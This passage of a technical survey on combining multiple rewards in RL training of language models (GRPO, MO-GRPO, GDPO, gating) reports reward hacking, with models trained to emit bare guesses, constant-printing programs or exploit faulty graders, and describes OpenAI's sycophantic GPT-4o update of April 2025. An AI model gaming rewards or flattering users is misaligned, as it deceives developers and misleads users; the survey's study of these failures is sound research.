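Ichihara and colleagues' method, MO-GRPO, divides each reward by its standard deviation before adding the rewards together with all weights set to 1. Multiplying a reward by ten has no effect, because its standard deviation also grows tenfold. Two uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original spreads.

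Translation models were trained with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, and the readability reward varied more. A Llama model trained with GRPO to translate English into Japanese learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by answering in English. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly and GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's output 68.8% of the time.

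In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, against 5.6% with MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a wrong-language penalty to the readability reward, these rates fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and the preference rates were 71.5% and 74.0%. They also computed each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and kept them fixed. This prevented the hacking nearly as well, so a sensible scale seems to matter more than recomputing it for every group.

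*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum, then subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Some runs failed to converge without this normalisation. In the code on NVIDIA's *GDPO* project page, GRPO applies the weights to the raw rewards, while GDPO applies them to the standardised rewards, so a weight of 2 doubles the contribution of that standardised reward to the sum.

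Liu and colleagues use a small example to explain why they standardise each reward separately. A group has two responses, and each response receives two rewards that are either 0 or 1. Each response therefore has a total of 0, 1 or 2, which gives six possible pairs of totals if order is ignored. The table shows the advantages before the batch step, calculated with the sample standard deviation.

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | Separate standardisation |
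|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0, 1 and 1, or 2 and 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |

GRPO produces only two patterns of advantages from the six pairs. It divides a lead of 2 by a standard deviation twice as large as for a lead of 1, so both leads give the same advantages. Separate standardisation gives ±0.71 for each reward on which the responses differ, so a response that scores higher on both rewards gets twice the advantage of one that scores higher on only one. Both methods favour the same response in every row, but they differ in how strongly this prompt affects the policy compared with the other prompts in the batch.

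Liu and colleagues extend the argument to three responses that each earn exactly one of the two rewards, and claim that GDPO gives them non-zero advantages where GRPO gives zero. This is wrong when the rewards are weighted equally. Because each response earns one reward and misses the other, its two standardised scores are equal and opposite, and they cancel.

In larger groups, the two methods can also rank responses differently, because separate standardisation gives more weight to rewards that few responses earn. If one of eight responses is correct and four are short, being correct is worth 3 points and being short is worth 2. If seven of the eight are short, being short is also worth 3. The effective weights therefore change from prompt to prompt and as the policy improves.

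### How GDPO compares with GRPO

For tool calling, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt. One reward was for correct format and the other, from −3 to 3, was for how well the tool calls matched the correct ones. They averaged the results over five runs. For maths, they trained three models on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per prompt. One reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying under 4,000 tokens. The table shows the tool-calling results for the smaller Qwen2.5 model and the maths results on AIME. Of the five maths benchmarks, AIME was the one where all three models most often exceeded the token limit before training.

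| Test and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B: accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B: correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B: accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B: too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
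| AIME, Qwen3-4B-Instruct: accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B-Instruct: too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

On AIME, all three models were less accurate after GDPO training than before it, though their answers were far shorter. GDPO's advantage over GRPO there was mostly a smaller loss of accuracy. Across the three models and all five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in 10, less accurate in four and tied in one.

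The larger tool-calling model improved less, from 39.2% accuracy with GRPO to 40.9% with GDPO. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The smaller model then reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format. They attributed this to unstable training. It may also have mattered that the correctness reward's range was six times as wide as the format reward's.

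The coding experiment used DeepSeek-R1-7B and 24,000 problems. With rewards for passing tests and for short, fully correct programs, GDPO raised the average pass rate over four test sets from 60.9% to 63.4%, with about the same share of overlong answers. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were almost equal (61.9% and 62.0%), but GDPO reduced the share of faulty programs from 14.2% to 12.8% and of overlong answers from 15.5% to 12.1%.

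Later comparisons by other groups are less favourable to GDPO. Leng and colleagues trained three models on their mixture of maths, code, instruction following and writing. GDPO's average over 15 benchmarks was 0.4 points below GRPO's on one model, 0.5 above on another and 1.4 below on the third. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four sizes of coding model with seven rewards. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other on the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points on the largest.

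Hu and colleagues' own method did better than both on all four. It keeps GRPO's weighted sum but divides the group's advantages by a sum of correlations between the rewards instead of by the variance of the total reward. In one of their examples, one of three rewards supplies 91% of that variance. Since the method doesn't change the order of the responses in each group, at least some of the benefit of rescaling seems to come from changing how strongly each prompt affects the policy update.

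### What a common scale leaves undecided

Giving every reward the same influence is also a choice of weights. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that it can be a poor one when priorities differ, as with safety and style, or when one reward model is less reliable than another. In their instruction-following test, one reward was higher for long answers and the other for answers close to a reference length. Training a Qwen model with MO-GRPO barely changed either score. The first went from 5.55 to 5.51 and the second from 0.42 to 0.44. They consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter, but a developer who cared more about one of them would have gained very little from the training run.

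Standardising also doesn't solve the problem of the group of eight in which the only correct answer is too long and badly formatted. Each of the three rewards separates that response from the other seven, so all three have the same standard deviation. The correct response gets +2.65 for correctness and −2.65 for each of the other two rewards, a total of −2.65, exactly as under GRPO. The scales already match, but nothing specifies that correctness should count for more. It is therefore not very surprising that Li and colleagues later saw MO-GRPO collapse onto the easier reward, or that Liu and colleagues had to make the length reward conditional on a correct answer to make training follow their priorities more reliably.

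Standardising within a group can create a conflict where there was none. Eight harmless soup recipes should all get the same safety score, so that safety has no effect, but a learned reward model will more likely give them slightly different scores, say between 0.98 and 0.99. A fixed weight keeps these differences tiny, whereas dividing by their standard deviation makes them as influential as differences in helpfulness. Leng and colleagues calculate a similar case with eight correct answers, one of which has an auxiliary score 0.01 below the rest. Before the batch step, that answer gets −2.47, which is lower than the −1.87 a wrong answer gets in a group with four correct and four wrong answers.

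Any method that divides by a small spread shares GDPO's problem of magnifying noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, under GRPO's normalisation, the lower bound on the error of a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's training log, describes four attempts to standardise about five reward channels separately, none of which beat a simpler rule that put correctness first. The log attributes this to a diluted correctness signal, but the evidence is weak because one of the four runs was unstable and another ran out of memory.

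Fixed scaling factors, measured once on a representative set of prompts, avoid magnifying small differences in this way. They require an extra pass over the data and go out of date when the prompts change. With either method, the developer still has to set the weights afterwards.

### Calibration when each prompt has one reward model

Routing removes the need to add different scores on the same prompt, but a training batch still mixes prompts whose scores come from different reward models. Suppose half the batch is chat responses that score around 6, and the other half is responses to dangerous prompts that score around −2. An algorithm that subtracts the batch average from every score would use a baseline of about 2. Even an excellent refusal would then fall below the baseline, and the update would make it less likely.

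In CGPO, Xu and colleagues route prompts to calibrated reward models. CGPO computes a separate update for each category and combines them in a weighted sum, so the level of one model's scores can't affect another category's baseline. However, a reward model whose raw scores had five times the spread would give its category roughly five times the influence on the combined update. Under a shared KL penalty, the wider spread would also let the policy move further from the reference model on that category's prompts, as a smaller KL coefficient β would.

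Rescaling matters less in GRPO, which standardises each prompt's group separately and so removes differences in both level and spread between prompts. GDPO reintroduces some of the problem because its last step uses one mean and one standard deviation for all tasks. If writing prompts have three uncorrelated rewards and maths prompts have one, the summed scores for writing will have a standard deviation about 1.7 times as large, and writing will account for a larger share of the update. To avoid this, a developer can lower the weights on the writing rewards or rescale each task's total before mixing them.

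## How a summed reward gets gamed

A higher total reward does not guarantee a better response, even when the rewards are on a common scale and the weights are sensible. One reward model may overrate some kind of response, such as a long one, and that error carries into the sum. Even when every reward measures what it should, a policy may raise its total through the easy rewards while neglecting one that is hard to earn. More accurate reward models would fix only the first problem.

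### Errors that the sum inherits

Researchers often call reward hacking overoptimisation when it sets in after a period of real improvement. Human ratings at every stage of training would be expensive, so measuring overoptimisation requires a stand-in for true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model to label the comparisons for training smaller reward models, and then to score the policies trained on those smaller models.

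In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied overoptimisation of weighted sums of rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. When PPO maximised either reward alone, without a KL penalty, quality rose and then fell. They called the reward level at which quality peaked the proxy point. They then fitted quality as a function of both rewards and found that it peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points. A developer who finds a safe limit for each reward separately may therefore have the wrong limits for the sum.

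Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift to correlation between the rewards. This is plausible, because if two rewards both score long replies higher, their sum counts length twice. However, they studied only one pair of rewards, and the peak could also move because quality depends on both rewards. No run reached the peak of the fitted surface, and their measure of quality was an average of automatic scores for wording and variety, without human ratings. Their warning about weights doesn't depend on the explanation. Each reward stops tracking quality at a different point, so the best fixed weights depend on how long training lasts.

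In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent overoptimisation by using several reward models that all scored the same quality. They trained five small reward models on identical comparisons but with different random seeds, and used a larger gold model as the judge. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, which penalises disagreement among the models.

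The table compares these rules on three responses, with invented scores. Four reward models give the first response 0, and the fifth wrongly gives it 5. All five correctly give the second 0.8, but they also all give the third 1.5, which is far too high.

| Response | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, overrated by one model | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Decent, rated correctly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
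| Bad, overrated by all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Of the three rules, only the mean ranks the first bad response above the decent one. Coste and colleagues found a similar pattern in training. With noisy labels, the disagreement between the five models grew by a factor of about 2.5 when PPO maximised the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean had moved towards responses that some of the models overrated.

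Using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation in PPO but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 then prevented it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, and performance fell significantly.

None of the three rules helps with the third response, because the models all make the same mistake. Suppose each of k models makes errors with variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation c. The error of their average then has variance

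$$s^2\Big(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\Big)$$

Averaging five reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to 20% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts it only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. Li and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues' *Helping or Herding?* (2024) for this limit on ensembles. Models that start from the same pre-trained network and learn from the same data seem especially likely to share errors, but this design is still common. For example, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a baseline that averages five copies of one pre-trained model, fine-tuned with different seeds.

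A gold reward model can also miss errors that it shares with the reward models being optimised. If they all overrate long answers, longer answers will look like an improvement even when they are no better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their method does not measure any gap between the labels and what people want.

A more recent result on correlated rewards has the same limitation. Yuan and colleagues trained two models on an equally weighted sum of helpfulness, correctness and coherence, all scored by Wang, Xiong and colleagues' 19-objective reward model. The three scores were highly correlated, and training raised all of them instead of trading one for another. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, their average rose from 57.9 to 78.9 out of 100. But the same reward model scored the test responses, so the test could not detect errors shared by its three scores.

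### Why the easier reward can win

Li and colleagues study how a summed reward can fail even when each reward is accurate. Their mathematical model has one prompt and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The primary reward might be for a correct answer and the auxiliary reward for a short one. The policy can produce three kinds of response. A useless response earns nothing. An easy response, such as a short guess, always earns the auxiliary reward and sometimes the primary one. A serious attempt usually earns the primary reward but may fail completely.

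| Outcome | Easy response | Serious attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | η | η |
| Primary only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Auxiliary only | 1 − η | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The number η describes how compatible the rewards are, and ρ describes how reliably a serious attempt succeeds when it doesn't earn both.

The theorem covers symmetric ways of combining the two rewards, where a response that earns only one gets the same score whichever one it is. Earning one reward must also score higher than earning none, and earning both must score at least as high as earning one. An equal-weight sum meets these conditions. When the conditions hold and η and ρ are both below 1, the average GRPO update drives the probability of the easy response to 1, whatever the policy's initial probabilities.

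The reason is visible in the expected scores. If f is the combined score, the easy response leads the serious attempt by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

Suppose η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9. A serious attempt is then correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, so its total reward averages 1.01. The easy response is correct only 10% of the time, but it is always short, so it averages a higher total of 1.10.

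The proof uses the fact that a response's GRPO advantage never falls when its reward rises and the rest of the group stays the same. Li and colleagues compare an easy response with a serious attempt, matched so that they earn both rewards in the same cases. In those cases they tie. Otherwise the easy response gets one reward, while the serious attempt gets one or none. The easy response therefore has a higher average advantage than the serious attempt, and the useless response has the lowest. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so the easy response's average is positive and the useless response's is negative, and the useless response dies out. Once only the other two kinds are left, the easy response's average advantage is positive and the serious attempt's is negative, so the serious attempt dies out too.

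Training can appear to work before the easy response takes over. Each update changes common kinds of response more than rare ones, so serious attempts may become more common at first. In one calculation, the policy starts with 45% serious attempts, 5% easy responses and 50% useless ones. The share of serious attempts initially rises, but after about 10,000 updates, 99% of responses are easy ones.

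The theorem covers only the average update, without sampling noise, clipping or a KL penalty, and assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for each kind of response. More importantly, it assumes that no kind of response is reliably good at both tasks. If the policy could learn to write short, correct answers that earned both rewards 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, those answers would earn 1.2 on average, more than the easy response does. The proof also works for GRPO without division by the standard deviation, but not for MO-GRPO, which sometimes kept the serious attempt in Li and colleagues' calculations.

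Whether the outcome counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. If only correctness matters, the easy response is worse whenever ρ is above zero. If the developer values correctness at w_P and brevity at a smaller w_A, the serious attempt is better only when ρw_P is greater than w_A. A developer who valued the two equally would have no reason to object to the easy response, so part of the problem is that equal weights often don't match the developer's priorities.

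### What happened in training

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on maths and programming, with a correct answer as the primary reward and synthetic auxiliary rewards. One auxiliary reward for maths was given for responses under 200 tokens. Another was given for negative final answers, to imitate a faulty grader, because only about 5% of the right answers were negative. For programming, the auxiliary reward was given for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. A separate test lowered the limit to 3 milliseconds, and no correct program was that fast. The table shows pass@4, the share of held-out problems that at least one of four responses solves.

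| Auxiliary reward | Model | Before training | Correctness alone | Equal sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, under 200 tokens | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 |
| Maths, under 200 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 |
| Maths, negative answer | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 |
| Maths, negative answer | Qwen3-4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 |
| Program under 60 ms | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 |
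| Program under 60 ms | Qwen3-4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 |
| Program under 3 ms | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| Program under 3 ms | Qwen3-4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 |

With the brevity reward, both maths models ended up writing about nine tokens, just enough for an answer. Qwen3-1.7B trained on correctness alone used 205 tokens to work out the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, and correctly answered 4. The version trained on the equal sum answered 1 without any working. The programming models learned to print a constant without reading the input.

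The equal sum ranks guessing above solving here. On held-out problems, Qwen3-4B trained on the sum was right 20.7% of the time and always short, for a total of 1.21. Trained on correctness alone, it was right 50.3% of the time and short 19.9%, for a total of 0.70. Li and colleagues also trained a policy to pursue brevity only in correct answers. It was right 43.8% of the time and short 70.5%, but its total of 1.14 was still lower than that of the policy trained on the sum.

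Taking the lower of the two rewards, which had worked well in Coste and colleagues' ensembles, did no better with the brevity reward. Pass@4 was 0.142 for the smaller model and 0.219 for the larger. Under this rule, a response scores only if it is both correct and short. Before training, 0.3% of Qwen3-4B's responses were both, whereas about one in five bare guesses was right, so guessing was the quickest way to earn a reward.

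A KL penalty did not solve the problem either. With a coefficient of 0.01, both maths models still collapsed under both auxiliary rewards, and with a coefficient of 1 they hardly learned anything. Li and colleagues did not try any values in between, such as the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*.

The token limit probably made these results worse. Before training, Qwen3-4B's responses averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512, so many must have been cut off before reaching an answer, which made the correctness reward unusually hard to earn at the start. Li and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B with a limit of 4,096 tokens. With the brevity reward, the model gave nine-token answers for a period but recovered to 57.9% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for the correctness reward alone. With the negative-answer reward, its accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only run for most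 of training and then fell to 4.4%, a failure that would not have appeared in a shorter experiment.

Llama-3.1-8B is a partial exception. It trained on easier problems and already got 55% of them right. When rewarded with an equal sum of correctness and brevity, it learned to reason in under 128 tokens and ended with an accuracy between 55% and 62%, compared with 76.6% when rewarded for correctness alone. This fits the theory in that correctness was easier to earn, but adding the brevity reward still lowered accuracy considerably.

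A model that starts with low accuracy can also collapse while its accuracy rises. Llama-3.2-3B got only about 6% of the hard maths problems right before training. Training on correctness alone raised this to 20.1%. The equal sum raised it only slightly less, to 17.2%, but the typical answer was eight tokens long. Yuan and colleagues found that an equal sum nearly doubled the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, but that figure alone does not rule out a similar shortcut.

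### Why a small weight may not help

Giving brevity a weight of 0.1 and correctness a weight of 0.9 may not prevent gaming, because GRPO's rescaling cancels the brevity weight whenever every response in a group gets the same correctness reward. The table shows two groups of eight responses, each with three short, wrong ones. In the first group, the other five are long and wrong. The second group is the same except that one of the long responses is correct.

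| Group | Weights (correct / short) | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None correct | 1 / 1 | none | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| None correct | 0.9 / 0.1 | none | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One correct | 1 / 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| One correct | 0.9 / 0.1 | +2.61 | −0.17 | −0.52 |

The smaller weight makes short guesses less likely when one response is correct, as intended. But when none is correct, GRPO still pushes the policy towards short guesses as strongly as it does with equal weights.

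How much this matters depends on how often a group contains no correct response. With groups of eight, that happens 66% of the time if the policy solves the problem 5% of the time, which is about Qwen3-4B's average before training, but only 0.4% of the time if it solves the problem half the time.

Li and colleagues calculated which weights were safe in their two-reward model when no response could earn both rewards. When serious attempts succeeded at least 75% of the time, any auxiliary weight smaller than the primary weight was safe. At a 50% success rate, the auxiliary weight had to stay below about half the primary weight if the policy started out making mostly serious attempts, and below 0.29 of it if the policy started out giving mostly easy responses. At a success rate of 20% or less, even an auxiliary weight one-thousandth of the primary weight was unsafe. A training set usually contains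 both easy and hard problems, so the same weight may be safe on some and harmful on others.

In the maths experiments, the 0.9/0.1 weighting prevented a collapse in one of four cases. Qwen3-4B with the negative-answer reward reached a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 for correctness alone, and only 4.1% of its answers were negative. The same weights gave a pass@4 of 0.040 on Qwen3-1.7B. Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on that smaller model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but all of them ended with nearly 100% negative answers.

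With the brevity reward, a 0.9/0.1 weighting gave 0.202 on the smaller model and 0.213 on the larger, so using a stronger model did not make the weighting safe. Qwen3-4B resisted the negative-answer reward but not the brevity reward, possibly because its short guesses were right about 20% of the time, while answers forced to be negative were right only about 3%.

With these weights, unlike with equal weights, the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards ranks the policies correctly. Qwen3-4B trained on the 0.9/0.1 sum gave answers that were right 20.0% of the time and always short, for a weighted total of 0.28. The policy trained on correctness alone gets 0.47 by the same formula, even though it wasn't trained on the sum.

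The weights would keep their effect if the division by the standard deviation were left out. In Li and colleagues' model, the serious attempt then wins whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below ρ, the success rate of serious attempts. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it wins on any problem where serious attempts succeed more than 11% of the time. Their language model experiments without the division used only equal weights.

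### Different responses with the same score

Yuan and colleagues describe the problem as a loss of information when rewards are summed. With equal weights, a correct answer that is badly formatted and too long gets 1 point, and so does a wrong answer that is well formatted but too long. They call this profile aliasing, where a profile is the list of a response's separate rewards. The policy update uses only the total, so it treats these two responses the same.

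Aliasing alone would make training slower or less precise. A bigger danger is what the paper calls shortcut lock-in, where the policy learns the easy rewards early and then produces too few correct answers to learn from. In the paper's run that ended in short, well-formatted but wrong answers, the combined format and length reward rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2, as correctness fell. If every problem were equally hard, that fall would raise the share of groups of eight responses with no correct answer from about 9% to 47%. In those groups, the correctness reward has no effect on the update.

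Yuan and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for correctness and 0.75 each for format and length. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 45.9%, better than the 37.5% with equal weights but still well below the 55.9% before training. With these weights, a correct answer that fails on format and length gets 1.5, the same as a wrong answer that satisfies both. A slightly larger weight on correctness would break the tie, but it would not help in groups without a correct answer.

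The training algorithm also made a large difference. With the same three rewards and equal weights, PPO ended at 54.3% accuracy, GDPO at 52.5% and GRPO at 37.5%. PPO also trains on the summed reward, so the information lost in the sum can't explain all of GRPO's failure. GRPO compares responses only within a small group, which probably contributes.

The effect was weaker on questions that required cited sources. Yuan and colleagues gave equal weight to correctness and citation quality and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on two sets of questions. On one set, both scores improved for both models. On the other, Llama's citation score rose from 38.9 to 71.7 while its correctness score fell from 21.7 to 14.8. Qwen showed the same pattern with smaller changes.

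Many of the rewards in these experiments are partly artificial. Li and colleagues designed all their auxiliary rewards for the tests, and Yuan and colleagues added a length rule to the usual maths rewards. The experiments show that a sum can fail in this way, but they give little evidence of how often the rewards companies use conflict so sharply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One case in a deployed product occurred in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

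*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. A GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and believed that the update's changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

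If this account is right, both kinds of failure were involved, because the ratings overvalued agreeable answers and adding them to the reward reduced the main signal's influence. By Ichihara and colleagues' formula for GRPO, adding an uncorrelated reward with the same spread and weight lowers the main reward's correlation with the advantage from 1 to 0.71, even if the main reward's weight is unchanged. OpenAI did not publish the weights or formula it used to combine the signals, so the size of the effect in GPT-4o is unknown. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed.

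Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model also did well in automated evaluations and a small user trial, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. In such trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and it had just added the same kind of feedback to training. If users tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in the trial too.

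## Gates, constraints and changing weights in place of a fixed sum

A fixed sum lets a response earn points for being short or well formatted even when it gets the main thing wrong. The alternatives below still score every response on all the rewards but combine the scores differently.

### Gating one reward on another

The simplest change is to withhold an easy reward until the response has earned a harder one. Liu and colleagues write this as

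$$\tilde r_k = \begin{cases} r_k & \text{if } r_l \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where r_l is the reward that matters more and t is a threshold. In their maths experiments, a response gets the length reward only if it is correct and has at most 4,000 tokens. A wrong answer then totals 0, a correct long answer 1 and a correct short answer 2.

In the earlier group of eight, the only correct response was too long and badly formatted, and GRPO gave it an advantage of −2.65. If only correct responses can earn the format and length rewards, that response scores 1, the other seven score 0, and its advantage becomes +2.65. When no response in a group is correct, they all score 0 and the group doesn't change the policy. So the gate also removes the push towards short guesses, which remains when brevity is just given a small weight.

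Liu and colleagues compared the gate with giving correctness more relative weight. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a weight of 1 on correctness and weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length. Without the gate, lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points, and a lower weight did not always make answers longer. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. With the gate, each cut in the weight made overlong answers more common, so the weight could be used to control length.

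The table averages their results over five maths benchmarks, with both rewards weighted equally.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 70.3% | 4.9% |

Under GRPO, the gate allowed longer answers without raising average accuracy. Accuracy rose 3.1 points on AIME but fell about a point on each of three other benchmarks. Under GDPO, which standardises each reward separately, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. Part of that gain may come from the extra length, since Liu and colleagues did not compare models with equally long answers. The gate also had little to correct, because this model already solved most of the problems and the ordinary length reward had not made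 it start guessing.

### Trust-anchored gating

Li and colleagues tested a gate on models that did collapse. Their method, trust-anchored gating, multiplies the primary reward by a bonus for the auxiliary one:

$$R = R_{\text{primary}}\,\frac{1+\lambda R_{\text{aux}}}{1+\lambda}$$

When λ is 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. These scores are half of Liu and colleagues' gated totals, and GRPO cancels constant factors, so the two rules produce the same updates when rewards are pass-or-fail. Li and colleagues add a proof and a way to choose the primary reward, which they call the anchor, when the developer doesn't know which reward to trust.

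The anchor is the reward that moves the model least when used alone. To find it, they train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and measure how far each copy has moved from the original. The idea is that a reward with a loophole will drive the policy towards odd behaviour it almost never showed before, such as making every final answer negative. Once they have chosen the anchor, they start the real training again from the original model.

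The measure is the KL divergence per token, calculated on text written by the trained copy. Suppose a shortcut makes up one response in a thousand before the short run and half of all responses after it. Measured on the copy's responses, the divergence is 2.76, or 6.21 if the shortcut started at one response in a million. Measured on the original model's responses, it is about 0.69 in both cases, because the original model hardly ever produces the shortcut. On Qwen3-4B, measuring on the copy's responses gave the right anchor, correctness (1.01 against 4.18 for brevity), while measuring on the original model's responses would have given brevity (0.15 against 0.68 for correctness). Measuring on the copy's responses gave correctness as the anchor in all eight of Li and colleagues' main comparisons, with the auxiliary reward moving the policy between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did.

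These tests favoured the procedure because they had an exact check for correctness and auxiliary rewards that were easy to exploit. A reward that nearly every response already earns, such as a check for polite wording, would hardly move the policy, so the procedure would probably choose it as the gate. Correctness and brevity would then both be auxiliary rewards inside the gate, added with equal weight, and the original problem would return. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward that barely moves the policy doesn't necessarily reflect what the developer wants. A developer who already knows that correctness comes first can skip the procedure.

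The proof uses the same simplified model of easy responses and serious attempts as their theorem on symmetric sums. If the anchor is the primary reward and serious attempts sometimes succeed, the average GRPO update drives the probability of a serious attempt to 1 for any positive λ and any starting policy. Under the gate, an easy response that earns only the auxiliary reward gets the lowest possible score, so its advantage is never positive. In the earlier example, the equal sum gave the easy response 1.10 and the serious attempt 1.01. The gate with λ = 1 gives them 0.10 and 0.505. The proof gives no useful estimate of how long the switch to serious attempts takes. It can take more than a million updates when serious attempts rarely succeed or the two behaviours usually earn the same rewards.

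The table shows pass@4 in the maths experiments. The last two columns are for rules discussed further on.

| Auxiliary reward and model | Correctness alone | Gate | Minimum | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.453 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| Under 200 tokens, Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.581 | 0.219 | 0.222 |
| Negative answer, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.494 | 0.387 | 0.035 |
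| Negative answer, Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.051 | 0.040 |

With the brevity reward, the gate made Qwen3-4B's responses 44% shorter than training on correctness alone did, at 175 tokens against 310. With the negative-answer reward, the model trained with the gate did not exploit the loophole. In the programming tests, pass@4 stayed within 0.01 of the correctness-only result or exceeded it, and programs rewarded for speed ran about 50 milliseconds faster on average.

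The gate still lowers accuracy somewhat when brevity and correctness conflict. With λ = 1, a correct short answer earns twice the reward of a correct long one. If the policy is right in 80% of its long answers and 50% of its short ones, short answers earn an average reward of 0.5 and long ones 0.4, so training favours short answers. This may explain why the two Llama models' accuracy fell from 76.6% to 65.7% and 62.7%. A smaller λ should protect accuracy better, since at 0.25 a short answer earns more on average only if it is at least 80% as likely to be right as a long one. But when Li and colleagues tried five values from 0.25 to 4 on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% with no steady trend.

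Gating also requires one reward to have clear priority. Li and colleagues leave open what to do when there are several primary rewards, or when none deserves priority. For example, a developer can gate helpfulness on safety, but a useless refusal then still receives half the maximum score when λ is 1.

### Products and minimums

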